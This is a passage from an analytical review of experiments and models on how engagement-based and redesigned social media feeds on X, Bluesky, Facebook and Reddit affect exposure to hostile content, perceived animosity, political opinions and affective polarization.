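In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's engagement-ranked timeline with a chronological one and asked users about posts from both. The algorithm showed them more emotional posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about that side, and they did not prefer the political posts the algorithm picked. This fits Epstein and colleagues' doubts about engagement as a measure of what users value. But a reaction to a single post may not last, so the study is better evidence of what the feed shows than of how it changes users' attitudes.

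In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues studied the same platform, by then called X. They used a browser extension to capture the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and the chronological feed of several hundred users. Posts averaged 13,212 likes in the algorithmic feed and 2,781 in the chronological feed. The two feeds also differed in their mix of authors and politics.

| Share of posts | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
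|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| With conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

News organizations lost more than half their share, while activists and entertainers gained. The algorithm boosted conservative posts more than liberal ones, though among activists it mainly favored those on the user's own side. These figures don't measure hostility, but a feed with less from news organizations and more from activists is probably more one-sided.

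Outsiders can't control X's algorithm, so a team led by the psychologist William Brady built its own feeds on Bluesky, a Twitter-like network that allows this. The experiment appears in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election* (Brady, Doyle and colleagues, 2026). The team recruited 2,000 active American users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant used one of three feeds, assigned at random:

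- The engagement feed started with the posts that had drawn the most reactions across Bluesky in the past day and week, then chose those most similar to posts the user had liked.
- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first. It drew on posts from Bluesky as a whole, so it was broader than a typical chronological feed of followed accounts.
- The redesigned feed, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", also started with popular posts. Among posts on political and social issues, it moved down those that software rated as toxic and those by people who had posted more than five times in 24 hours. It moved up posts that the software rated as constructive.

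The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content the most, compared with the chronological feed. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) reports an increase of roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports a 57.3% increase for political posts after the election, so the figure of nearly 80% probably refers to outrage.

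The chronological feed closely matched the overall mix of posts on Bluesky, where nearly a quarter were political and 6% were toxic. The redesigned feed had fewer toxic, political and moralized posts than the engagement feed, but still more moral and emotional posts than Bluesky as a whole.

Some of this improvement follows from the design. The ranking formula penalizes toxicity, although Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team was not making "any kind of top-down decision about content itself". One of the paper's referees objected that such a feed would almost mechanically show less moralized and emotional material. Brady and colleagues replied that posts can be moral and emotional without being toxic, as calls to collective action often are. By that reasoning, the drop in outrage is more informative than the drop in toxicity.

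The labels are also imperfect. The toxicity software classes a comment as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and likely to make someone leave a discussion. Brady and colleagues' examples of posts it flagged include a delighted, profanity-filled message about improvements to design software. Their tool for spotting posts about social groups matched human coders' labels only 62% of the time, so they replaced it with a language model that reached 80%.

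The redesigned feed also showed slightly fewer constructive posts than the engagement feed, although the team had built it to promote them. About 10% of the posts the software rated as constructive also expressed moral outrage, which engagement ranking favors. The penalty on frequent posters also demoted reasoned commentary, because some of them wrote a lot of it.

### How small advantages grow

The engagement feed combined two signals, a post's popularity across the platform and its fit with the user's history. Brady and colleagues found that popularity contributed more of the toxic political content than fit did. The toxic share peaked at 15.8% among posts from accounts users did not follow, compared with 10.0% among posts from accounts they followed.

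Popularity ranking can turn a small difference in reactions into a large difference in reach. Suppose 2.2% of viewers react to an insulting post and 2.0% react to a polite one. Both start with the same number of views, and in each later round the platform divides views in proportion to the previous round's reactions. The ratio of the insulting post's views to the polite post's views then grows by 10% each round.

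| Rounds of ranking | Views of the insult for each view of the polite post | Insult's share of the two posts' views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 7 | 1.9 | 66% |
| 24 | 9.8 | 91% |

The percentages are invented, and no real feed works this simply. Platforms tailor feeds to each user's tastes and drop old posts, which limits the number of rounds. But authors can see which of their posts did well and write more like them, so the advantage may carry over to new posts.

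The reactions may also come from a small group. Hardly any of the study's participants engaged with toxic or moralized posts, according to Kellogg Insight, and Brady describes a "massive asymmetry" in who produces and rewards them. Ranking posts by this minority's reactions can therefore fill other people's feeds with posts they would never have reacted to themselves.

There is good evidence from Twitter and the Bluesky experiment that engagement-based ranking promotes divisive posts. The size of the effect varies with the platform and the news. On Facebook in 2020, few posts in the ranked feed were uncivil, but their share was almost twice that in the chronological feed, even though Meta was trying to make its algorithm less inflammatory at the time.

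### What users come to believe about others

In weekly surveys, Brady's team asked participants how Democrats and Republicans feel about each other. Northwestern University reports that people with the engagement feed perceived more hostility than those with the chronological feed, particularly after the election. Lees and colleagues analyzed surveys from around the 2020 election and found that most partisans already overestimated how much the other side disliked them. A feed that adds to this impression is therefore likely to worsen a common mistake.

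The results on other beliefs are less straightforward. Participants estimated what percentage of Bluesky posts were political or toxic. They also rated how acceptable they found toxic political posts, and how acceptable they thought other users found them, from −50 (very inappropriate) to 50 (very appropriate). The table shows the differences between feeds in points, and "n.s." marks those that were not statistically significant.

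| Answer | Engagement feed compared with chronological | Redesigned feed compared with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Share of posts that are political, before the election | −3.22 | −0.09 (n.s.) |
| Share of posts that are political, after | −0.98 (n.s.) | −0.80 (n.s.) |
| Share of posts that are toxic, before | −3.75 | +1.52 (n.s.) |
| Share of posts that are toxic, after | −1.28 (n.s.) | +0.76 (n.s.) |
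| How acceptable others find toxic posts, before | −5.19 | +3.42 |
| How acceptable others find toxic posts, after | −4.78 | +3.13 (n.s.) |
| Own view of toxic posts, before | −4.15 | +3.93 |
| Own view of toxic posts, after | −4.05 | +3.66 |

The researchers had predicted that the engagement feed would make toxic posts seem more common. But before the election, its users gave lower estimates than people with the chronological feed, although they had seen more such posts. People with the chronological feed overestimated the toxic share by about 30 points, so a drop of almost 4 points brings the average estimate closer to the truth. Brady and colleagues calculate accuracy as the perceived share minus the true share and describe this drop as reduced accuracy, which is misleading.

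The engagement feed did lead its users to underestimate how accepting the rest of Bluesky was of toxic posts. Brady suggested to Kellogg Insight that people see others fighting back against toxic posts and conclude that the community disapproves. A quotation from Brady in Northwestern's press release describes the opposite error, but the survey results match Kellogg Insight's account. Before the election, the redesigned feed closed about two thirds of the gap between the engagement and chronological feeds on this measure.

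In the last two rows of the table, people with the engagement feed were themselves less approving of toxic posts. This also counts against the common worry that people who see a lot of abuse come to regard it as normal.

After the election, people with the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. They logged in about as often, but this is weak evidence about whether a platform would lose users, because the study told everyone to log in twice a day. Northwestern University does not list lower animosity, perceived or felt, among the redesigned feed's benefits. A feed can apparently become less divisive and more pleasant without clearly improving how partisans see each other.

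The study has several limitations. Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 166 never opened their assigned feed, and only 1,475 completed enough of the study to be included in the analysis. Dropout was highest with the chronological feed, at 21.8% of those who had opened it, compared with 17.2% for the redesigned feed, though chance could explain the difference. The researchers filled in missing answers with the average for the same feed, which makes each group look more uniform than it was and can make differences seem more certain. They also did not correct their main tests for the number of comparisons. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a more evenly divided platform.

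The study was also too small to measure effects on behavior precisely. It did not generally find that the engagement feed made people like, share or write more divisive posts. But for most types of content, the data could rule out only very large changes, such as a fall of more than 50% to 70% or a rise of more than 100% to 175%.

Engagement-based ranking therefore probably makes users overestimate how much partisans dislike each other. That conclusion rests mainly on one experiment, which does not show that ranking distorts how users see other people in general.

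### What users come to think themselves

The Bluesky experiment gives limited evidence about users' own attitudes. Brady and colleagues asked participants about abortion, immigration, guns, the environment, taxes and health care, and measured how extreme their answers were. The engagement and chronological groups differed by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, and the data are consistent with engagement ranking making answers anywhere from about 1 point less extreme to 2 points more extreme.

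According to one referee's summary of the results, the chronological feed did reduce users' own animosity compared with the engagement feed. But Brady and colleagues had already made this a secondary outcome because their sample was too small. They had planned the sample to detect effects of about 0.10 standard deviations, while another referee noted that one of the larger published effects of a feed change on affective polarization was between 0.03 and 0.06. Small studies that find a significant effect of this kind tend to overstate its size, so the result is worth testing again in a larger sample.

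Gauthier and colleagues had more participants and a design that can separate the effects of starting to use an algorithmic feed from the effects of stopping. In 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. Of the 4,965 users in the study, 76% were on the algorithmic feed at the start and 24% had chosen the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks. Some people therefore switched to the algorithmic feed, some switched away from it, and the rest kept the feed they had. About 85% reported using their assigned feed most or all of the time.

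The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For the political opinions, a positive number means a more conservative answer.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 | −0.06 (n.s.) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 | 0.04 (n.s.) |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Trump are unacceptable | 0.08 | 0.00 (n.s.) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 | 0.01 (n.s.) |
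| All questions on policy and current news combined | 0.12 | 0.02 (n.s.) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (n.s.) | 0.00 (n.s.) |

After seven weeks, 25.2% of the people who had the algorithm switched on rejected the investigations of Trump on every ground the survey offered, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, were also more common among people with the algorithm on, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%.

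Switching the algorithm off did not reverse the effects of switching it on. A full reversal would have lowered the combined index by about 0.12, but the reported figures imply a change of between roughly −0.03 and 0.06. This part of the study had about three times as many people as the part that switched the algorithm on, so it should have detected a full reversal.

### Why switching off may change little

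Gauthier and colleagues trace the difference to the accounts people follow. Among users switched to the algorithm, 11.7% followed at least one of the conservative accounts the researchers tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Users switched to the algorithm also followed more conservative activists, while those who had it switched off barely changed which accounts they followed.

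A chronological feed can still reflect the algorithm's earlier recommendations. If the algorithm shows a user a post by an activist and the user follows that activist, the activist's posts will still appear when the user returns to the chronological feed. To measure this, Gauthier and colleagues compared the chronological feeds that the two groups would have seen at the end of the study. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the feeds of people who had spent the seven weeks with the algorithm.

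This explanation is plausible, but the study does not prove it. The researchers had lists of followed accounts for only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed, and they did not test whether the new accounts caused the change in opinions. People who had chosen a chronological feed were older and more often white and college graduates than other users, and they may also respond differently to an algorithm. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such traits, but they could not adjust for personality. Many of these users had probably seen the ranked feed before, since Twitter introduced it in 2016, so the study may not show how people respond the first time they see one.

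The explanation also limits what Meta's chronological-feed experiment can show, because the algorithm may already have shaped the participants' lists of friends and pages. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this may also be why a 2018 study in which people left Facebook altogether found lower polarization, since leaving removes both the followed accounts and the ranking. However, the 2020 deactivation study found almost no such effect.

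The explanation helps critics of ranking much less with affective polarization. Switching X's algorithm on did not measurably change it either, so the followed accounts had no measured effect to preserve. The figures suggest that Gauthier and colleagues could rule out changes of more than about 0.04 standard deviations in their combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. They could not rule out an effect as small as the one Stray and colleagues later achieved by reranking, or effects that take years to appear.

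Issue polarization may have increased, however, because the shift in opinions came mostly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. If Republicans become more conservative on an issue and Democrats don't change, the parties move further apart. The sample was too small to compare the groups reliably, and an algorithm that promoted liberal posts to Democrats as well might have different effects. This is still the best evidence so far that switching on an engagement-ranked feed can change political opinions, though it comes from a single platform over one summer.

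## Does reranking by content reduce hostility?

Reranking by content probably reduces hostility, but only slightly. Switching X's algorithm on or off changes a feed in many ways at once, so Gauthier and colleagues' null result for affective polarization doesn't show how people would respond if their feed became less hostile. Two field trials during the 2024 US election campaign tested this more directly. In one, researchers moved hostile political posts down the feed or added more of them. In the other, researchers compared five ways of giving people more constructive, surprising or reliable posts. Both teams changed the feeds inside participants' web browsers, so they didn't need a platform's permission.

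### How a browser extension changes a feed

When someone opens X on a computer, the web page fetches a batch of posts from X's servers and displays them in the order they arrive. A browser extension can alter a page as it loads, and a news release on EurekAlert! compares the one used on X to an ad blocker.

In the trial by Piccardi and colleagues, each batch contained about 35 posts, five of them advertisements. The extension intercepted each batch before it appeared on screen and sent the text of the posts to the researchers' server, where a small model picked out the political ones. A larger language model, GPT-3.5, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each political post, one for each attitude on Jia and colleagues' list, such as support for partisan violence. The server moved posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes, then returned the batch.

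This took about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. The control group's posts went through the same process but kept their original order, so the delay cannot explain any difference between the groups.

The server calculated how many places to lower a flagged post by multiplying the post's position by ten times the number of attitudes it expressed. A post in third place that expressed five attitudes dropped 150 places. Users could still reach it, but only by scrolling for a long time.

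Stray and colleagues used a similar extension on Facebook, Reddit and X. It did not move advertisements, or photos and videos that had no text to score. Their server had half a second to respond, so the three rankers that added posts drew them from a stock the researchers had prepared in advance.

A browser extension cannot change feeds in phone apps, so Piccardi and colleagues told participants to use X only in the browser during the study. Stray and colleagues accepted anyone who did at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer, so many participants probably kept seeing ordinary feeds on their phones. The researchers could reorder the posts that the platform sent and insert others they had collected, but they could not search everything the platform might have shown that user. The participants' friends kept their ordinary feeds.

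### One week of altered feeds on X

Piccardi and colleagues recruited American Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024, and 1,256 people completed the study. They accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts, which excluded about a quarter of the candidates. The study lasted ten days. The researchers left the feeds unchanged for the first three days to learn what participants normally saw, so the reranking lasted a week.

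Before the change, 32% of the posts participants saw were political, and the classifier flagged about a third of these. Flagged posts made up 10.6% of the feed, or about 17 of the 158 posts the average participant saw each day.

The researchers ran two experiments, each with its own control group. In the first, with 727 people, the server moved flagged posts lower in the feed. In the second, with 529 people, it inserted flagged posts that X had recently shown to other participants from the same party. The table shows the effects compared with the control groups. Ratings use scales from 0 to 100, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

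| | Flagged posts pushed down | Flagged posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts seen | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth toward the other party, day after the study | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) |
| Anger, asked in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

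Each result from the day after is barely statistically significant, and the true effect of pushing hostile posts down could be anywhere from almost nothing to four points. But the two experiments support each other, because chance would rarely produce shifts in the predicted direction in both. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), the version published in *Science*, reports no detectable difference in the effect between Democrats and Republicans.

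Participants probably didn't just give the answers they thought the researchers wanted. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and a statistical model could not predict from participants' comments who had received an altered feed.

The effects on emotion seem to have been brief. Participants' feelings of calm and excitement did not change, and when the researchers asked again after the study, the differences in anger and sadness were no longer significant. The placement of the in-feed questions helps explain this. In the first experiment, the control group saw a question directly after a flagged post, while the altered feed showed the same question where that post would have been. The in-feed answers therefore partly measure how people feel seconds after reading something hostile. The next day's survey is better evidence of a change in attitude, though it still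 came very soon afterward.

The sizes of the two effects are harder to explain. The first experiment removed about nine tenths of the flagged posts by pushing them down, while the second increased their number by less than a quarter, yet feelings changed by about the same amount in both. If every flagged post had the same influence, the first effect should have been about four times as large as the second. The added posts may have been more influential because the server chose them from the 100 that expressed the most hostile attitudes. They also came from the feeds of people in the participant's party, so they probably attacked the other side, whereas some of the posts pushed down would have attacked the participant's own side. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the true effects could differ considerably.

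It is also uncertain whether seeing less hostility caused the warming. The question on "biased evaluation of politicized facts" includes posts that discuss a controversial issue from a particular political stance, so an ordinary partisan argument could count toward the four criteria a post had to meet to be flagged. When the server moved flagged posts down, the next posts in the feed replaced them, whether or not they were political. By a rough calculation, the political share of the feed fell from about a third to about a quarter, so some of the warming could have come from seeing less politics.

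Jia and colleagues' laboratory test suggests this is not the whole explanation. Its feeds contained only political posts, and people still became less hostile when pro-democratic posts replaced the hostile ones. Piccardi and colleagues also compared the eight attitudes and found that participants who saw more partisan animosity, opposition to cooperation or biased evaluation of facts ended up colder toward the other party. But people with such feeds may differ from others in many ways, so this comparison cannot show which type of post made them colder.

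### Why the result differs from Facebook's

The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation* that the X experiment helps reconcile the mixed results of earlier trials. In his view, changing a feed's ideological mix often does little, but changing how much animosity it contains has a measurable effect. This fits Nyhan and colleagues' experiment, which changed the sources people saw but barely reduced incivility.

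It fits the chronological-feed experiment less well, since that feed cut uncivil posts on Facebook by almost half without changing affective polarization. This may be because halving the uncivil posts in an average Facebook feed removes only about four a day, while Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 flagged posts a day on X. The comparison is approximate because the two labels cover different content. Participants on X also had unusually political feeds in the middle of an election campaign, and the feed of someone who mostly follows football would contain much less hostility to remove. Another computer scientist, Daniel Gayo Avello, points out in the same article that participants had to be willing to install the extension.

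### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects extend to other platforms, longer periods and milder changes. They used five rankers, two they chose themselves and three they picked through a competition judged by academics. The table shows what each ranker did and its effect on the index of affective polarization, in standard deviations; "n.s." means not statistically significant.

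| Ranker | Change to the feed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed reasoning, compassion, respect, curiosity, shared interests or personal stories | −0.015 (n.s.) |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats, stereotypes, fearmongering and outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 (n.s.) |
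| Diverse Approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with posts on such issues that both sides would probably value | −0.011 (n.s.) |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15% of the feed, and removed nothing | −0.044 |

The first two rankers moved posts by an average of about 15 places in a list of 50. The Challenging Stereotypes ranker used the language model GPT-4o to find posts such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California, or a statement by a Democratic politician against reparations for Black Americans. It also used participants' survey answers to find posts they would disagree with from sources they usually agreed with.

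Diverse Approval used a smaller model, GPT-4o mini, to rate from 1 to 5 how much an average Republican and an average Democrat would value each post. A post needed a rating of at least 3 for both. The researchers did not systematically check these ratings against the opinions of real people, so the weak result may reflect inaccurate ratings rather than a flaw in the idea of bridging.

Add News took half its posts from moderate outlets and a quarter each from left-leaning and right-leaning ones, and matched the posts to the topics in each user's feed. Its apparent success suggests that feeds can reduce hostility without hiding politics. But it's unclear how it worked, because participants did no better at telling true headlines from false ones.

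With all five rankers combined, the index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. Trust in people in general rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. The rankers had no significant overall effect on empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other party's support for violence, well-being or news knowledge. They did change how long people spent on the platforms and how they rated their experience.

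### Warmer toward opponents, or cooler toward allies?

Affective polarization is the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other party, so it can shrink if they warm to the other party or cool toward their own. In Stray and colleagues' trial, feelings toward the other party warmed by 0.025 standard deviations and feelings toward participants' own party cooled by 0.028, though neither change was statistically significant on its own. Slightly more than half of the estimated reduction in the gap came from people liking their own party less, which many would not count as a reduction in hostility.

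This also affects the comparison with the trial on X, where Piccardi and colleagues found a 2.1-point rise in warmth toward the other party. Stray and colleagues' 1.5 points are a fall in the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party. If this thermometer change split between the parties in the same way as the index, warmth toward the other party rose by only about 0.7 points in Stray and colleagues' larger trial, a third of the effect on X. Stray and colleagues cite the 1.5 and 2.1 points side by side and suggest that this type of research may be producing replicable results.

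One would expect a smaller effect in the larger trial, whose participants spent an average of about eight or nine minutes a day on the three websites combined, compared with 44 minutes a day on X alone in the earlier trial. The earlier trial also excluded people with little political content in their feeds.

The figure of 0.027 makes the effect look slightly smaller than it was. It appears to be an average of changes in standardized answers, which the researchers did not rescale to the spread of the index itself. The thermometer gap fell by 1.48 points, and its standard deviation was 35.07, so by the usual calculation the change was about 0.04 standard deviations. On its own, however, the thermometer result just misses statistical significance, since the data are consistent with anything from a three-point fall to no change.

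### How well the result holds up

Most people who entered the larger trial did not finish it. More than 255,000 started the screening survey and about 17,000 installed the extension. Of these, 9,386 completed the first survey and kept the extension for at least a week, and 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. By then, participants had used their altered feeds for about three to four months, although the whole trial ran for six.

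Dropout would bias the result if an altered feed drove away the most hostile people. Stray and colleagues found no sign of this. About 53% of both the treated and control groups answered at least one later survey, and the people who stayed were similar across the two. The results still come only from people willing to keep research software on their computers, who may respond to a feed differently from others.

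The sample also leaned left, with 62% Democrats or people close to the party. This probably matters less, because the estimated fall in polarization was 0.026 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.032 among everyone else. News knowledge fell by 0.147 standard deviations among non-Democrats but did not fall among Democrats. This difference may be due to chance, since it was one of many subgroup comparisons. If it is real, the effect on non-Democrats' news knowledge is larger than any of the effects on polarization.

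The researchers planned before the trial to combine the five rankers in their analysis, so they did not choose this method in response to a weak result. Combining them shows whether changes of this general kind can reduce polarization, but not which change a platform should make. The estimates for all five rankers point in the same direction, but they are not independent confirmations, because the researchers compared every ranker with the same control group. If that group happened to become slightly more polarized for unrelated reasons, all five rankers would appear to help.

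Testing many outcomes also calls for caution, because it makes a false positive more likely. The reported figures imply that if the rankers had no effect, chance would produce a change in polarization at least this large, in either direction, about 2% of the time. A strict correction for the eight main survey measures would require this probability to be below 0.6%, and neither polarization nor social trust would pass. That standard may be too strict for polarization, which four of the five rankers were specifically designed to reduce. But the researchers' preregistered plan did not say exactly how they would combine the four polarization questions. Although they used the standard method, a result this close to the threshold could depend on such choices.

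Promoting good posts had a significant effect only when the ranker also demoted toxic ones. Stray and colleagues suggest that this may be important, but they note that the effects of the rankers with and without demotion were not statistically distinguishable, so the result doesn't show that a feed must push hostile posts down. Even the largest difference between any two of the five rankers, 0.033 standard deviations between Add News and Diverse Approval, could easily be due to chance. A platform choosing among them would have little evidence that the rankers that seemed to work best were better than the others.

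The trial also doesn't clearly show an effect outside X. When the researchers left out everyone who had used X in the two weeks before the feeds changed, the estimated fall in polarization was 0.015 standard deviations and no longer significant. The remaining participants were too few to rule out an effect as large as the overall one. But together with the earlier trial, this result makes the case for reranking stronger for X than for Facebook and Reddit.

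### What a comparison with yearly growth hides

Stanford University (2025) equates the two-point change on X with about three years of change in Americans' attitudes, and Stray and colleagues equate their 1.5 points with two and a half years of growth in the gap between the parties. These comparisons help readers judge an unfamiliar scale, but they make the effects sound larger than they are because the gap grows slowly. The thermometer gap in the larger trial averaged about 40 points, so a fall of 1.5 points removes less than 4% of it.

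The trials give no evidence that the effect accumulates, although expressing it in years also suggests that it could. If one week of a calmer feed reverses three years of growth, it doesn't follow that ten weeks would reverse thirty. The longer trial had a smaller effect, but the two trials differed in too many ways to show what happens over time. Stray and colleagues suspect that their effect had already levelled off, because users typically adjust to a new algorithm within about three months.

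The national trend also includes people who never use these platforms. If a fifth of American adults used a feed that narrowed their gap by 1.5 points, the national average would fall by 0.3 points, or about six months of growth, unless those users also influenced everyone else. A platform could test for such influence by changing the feed for everyone in some regions and not in others, which researchers with a browser extension cannot do.

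Neither trial shows how long the warmer feelings last once the ordinary feed returns. This matters less for a platform than for a one-time treatment, because a platform can leave the new ranking on. Holliday and colleagues found that effects faded, but most of the treatments they reviewed were one-off, so their finding is less of a concern here.

### Ranking rules and what people believe

Reranking might also change what people believe about political questions. *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form* (Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen, 2026) reports an online experiment that tested this with 1,500 participants. The experiment had two stages, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*. First, 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, upvoted, downvoted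 or ignored 72 short arguments on six topics, including religion, social media regulation and forecasts of events. Another 1,000 people then gave their views on these topics, read feeds of three posts and gave their views again.

The researchers used the votes from the first stage to build five types of feed:

- The random feed showed posts chosen by chance.
- The engagement feed showed the posts that had drawn the most reactions of any kind.
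- The personalized engagement feed showed posts that people on the reader's own political side had approved of.
- The bridging feed showed posts that both liberals and conservatives had approved of.
- The "intelligence" feed showed posts that the researchers expected to make the group's judgments more accurate.

The personalized engagement feed left people with the most polarized and least accurate beliefs, though they rated its posts as more insightful. The bridging feed brought liberals and conservatives closer together in some cases. The intelligence feed led to more accurate factual judgments than the random or engagement feed.

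*Social media algorithms shape the beliefs people form* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, 2026) concludes that small changes to an algorithm can have large effects. That may be true when people read three arguments and immediately answer a question about the topic. On a real feed, the same three posts would appear among hundreds of others, most of them not about politics. The study's personalized feed was also more one-sided than most real ones because it ranked posts by the approval of the reader's own side, whereas feeds such as X's also count replies, which people often write to posts they dislike.

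The bridging result is still useful because Burton and colleagues used votes from real liberals and conservatives, while Stray and colleagues' Diverse Approval ranker relied on a language model's predictions. A field trial that ranked political posts by such votes would test bridging more fairly. It would need to measure feelings as well as beliefs, since people can come to agree about how to regulate social media and still dislike each other's parties.

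## Does seeing the other side bring people together?

In some experiments, contact with opponents made people more moderate. In others it changed nothing, and in at least one it pushed some people further away. The network planners' methods account only for the first outcome, because they use the Friedkin–Johnsen model, in which opposing posts always pull readers' opinions closer. Different assumptions about how readers respond can lead to the opposite advice.

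### Three rules of influence

Under averaging, readers move part of the way toward every view they see. Under bounded confidence, they do this only for views close to their own and ignore the rest. Under repulsion, they move away from distant views.

*Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) combines the three. Opinions range from −1 to 1. A post attracts a reader if the gap between reader and author is below 0.3 and has no effect if the gap is between 0.3 and 0.9. At wider gaps, it pushes the reader away 40% as strongly as averaging would pull the reader closer. Araújo chose these values for the simulation rather than estimating them from data.

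Suppose Anna's opinion is −0.5 and Ben's is +0.5, so the gap is 1. Some posts in each feed come from the other person, and the rest match the reader's own view. In one round, averaging moves Anna toward Ben by the share of opposing posts times the gap. Repulsion moves her away from him by 40% of that distance. In each case, Ben moves as far as Anna does, in the opposite direction.

| Rule | Anna's opinion with 10% opposing posts | With 20% | Polarization index with 10% | With 20% |
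|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | −0.40 | −0.30 | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Bounded confidence | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repulsion | −0.54 | −0.58 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

Doubling the opposing posts lowers polarization under averaging, does nothing under bounded confidence and raises it under repulsion.

Bounded confidence has no effect here only because nobody's opinion lies between Anna's and Ben's. In a population with many moderates, Anna could move toward someone at −0.3, who is moving toward someone at −0.1. In Araújo's simulations without repulsion, the population split less into separate clusters when the feed ignored people's opinions.

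With repulsion switched on, the like-minded feed polarized the population the least. The average distance from the center reached 1.00, the maximum, with the feed that ignored opinions and about 0.95 with the one that favored controversy. With the feed that favored like-minded posts, it was about 0.79 when the simulation ended. This is because, under Araújo's formula, once the population has split into camps at ±0.5, the like-minded feed gives the other camp about 2% of its space, compared with 50% in the feed that ignores opinions. The camps therefore move apart about 28 times more slowly.

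The evidence for repulsion is weak. Araújo calls it contested because some studies that follow social networks over time support it, while laboratory experiments find little sign of it. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), a survey, also describes the experimental evidence as mixed.

### Biased assimilation

People can also become more extreme without being repelled by the other side, if they readily accept evidence for their own side and look for flaws in evidence against it. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. In a 1979 experiment, Lord and colleagues showed people with opposing views the same inconclusive evidence, and both sides became more extreme.

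Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012), in *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, turned this into a formula. Opinions run from 0 to 1. A person with opinion x reads sources whose average position is s, and updates to

new x = (wx + xᵇs) / (w + xᵇs + (1 − x)ᵇ(1 − s))

where w is the weight on the person's present opinion and b is the strength of the bias. When b is 0, this is ordinary averaging. The table shows the next opinion of someone who starts at 0.7, with w set to 1.

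| Bias | Agreeable feed (s = 0.7) | Balanced feed (s = 0.5) | Opposing feed (s = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (b = 0) | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Strong (b = 2) | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 |

With a strong bias, even the balanced feed makes this person more extreme, as in the 1979 experiment, but the agreeable feed does so faster. In this formula, adding opposing posts always leaves the reader less extreme than they would have been without them, which is not true of repulsion. A researcher who only compared people before and after reading a balanced feed could mistake the effect of bias for repulsion, so a test of opposing posts needs a control group.

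Dandekar and colleagues also proved that averaging alone can never increase the disagreement index, however strongly people prefer like-minded company. A planner who assumes people only average their opinions therefore rules out the possibility that contact could drive them apart. But in their model of a network with two like-minded groups, disagreement grows if the bias parameter b is at least 1.

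### A month of opposing tweets

In the best-known field experiment, seeing posts from the other side seemed to push people further from it. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 1,652 Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. The survey took place in October 2017. A week later, they offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. It retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, opinion leaders, news organizations and nonprofit groups on the other side. Participants did not know beforehand what it would share, and they could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about its posts.

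About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans accepted the offer. By the end, Republicans who had received it were 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale of policy views than those who had not, a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. Democrats who had received it were 0.02 points more liberal, which could easily be due to chance.

Bail and colleagues also report that the effect on Republicans grew with compliance, up to 0.60 points among the 53 who answered every question about the posts correctly. This pattern adds less evidence than it seems to, because the method attributes the whole difference between the two groups to the people who complied. The estimate therefore rises automatically as the definition of compliance gets stricter. The statistical strength of the result hardly changed across definitions.

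The experiment measured policy views, so it does not show whether Republicans came to dislike Democrats more. The researchers could not rule out that participants were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind. The accounts belonged to prominent people and organizations, who tend to be more polarized than ordinary voters. The payments may also have kept people reading posts they would normally have skipped.

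### News that people agreed to follow

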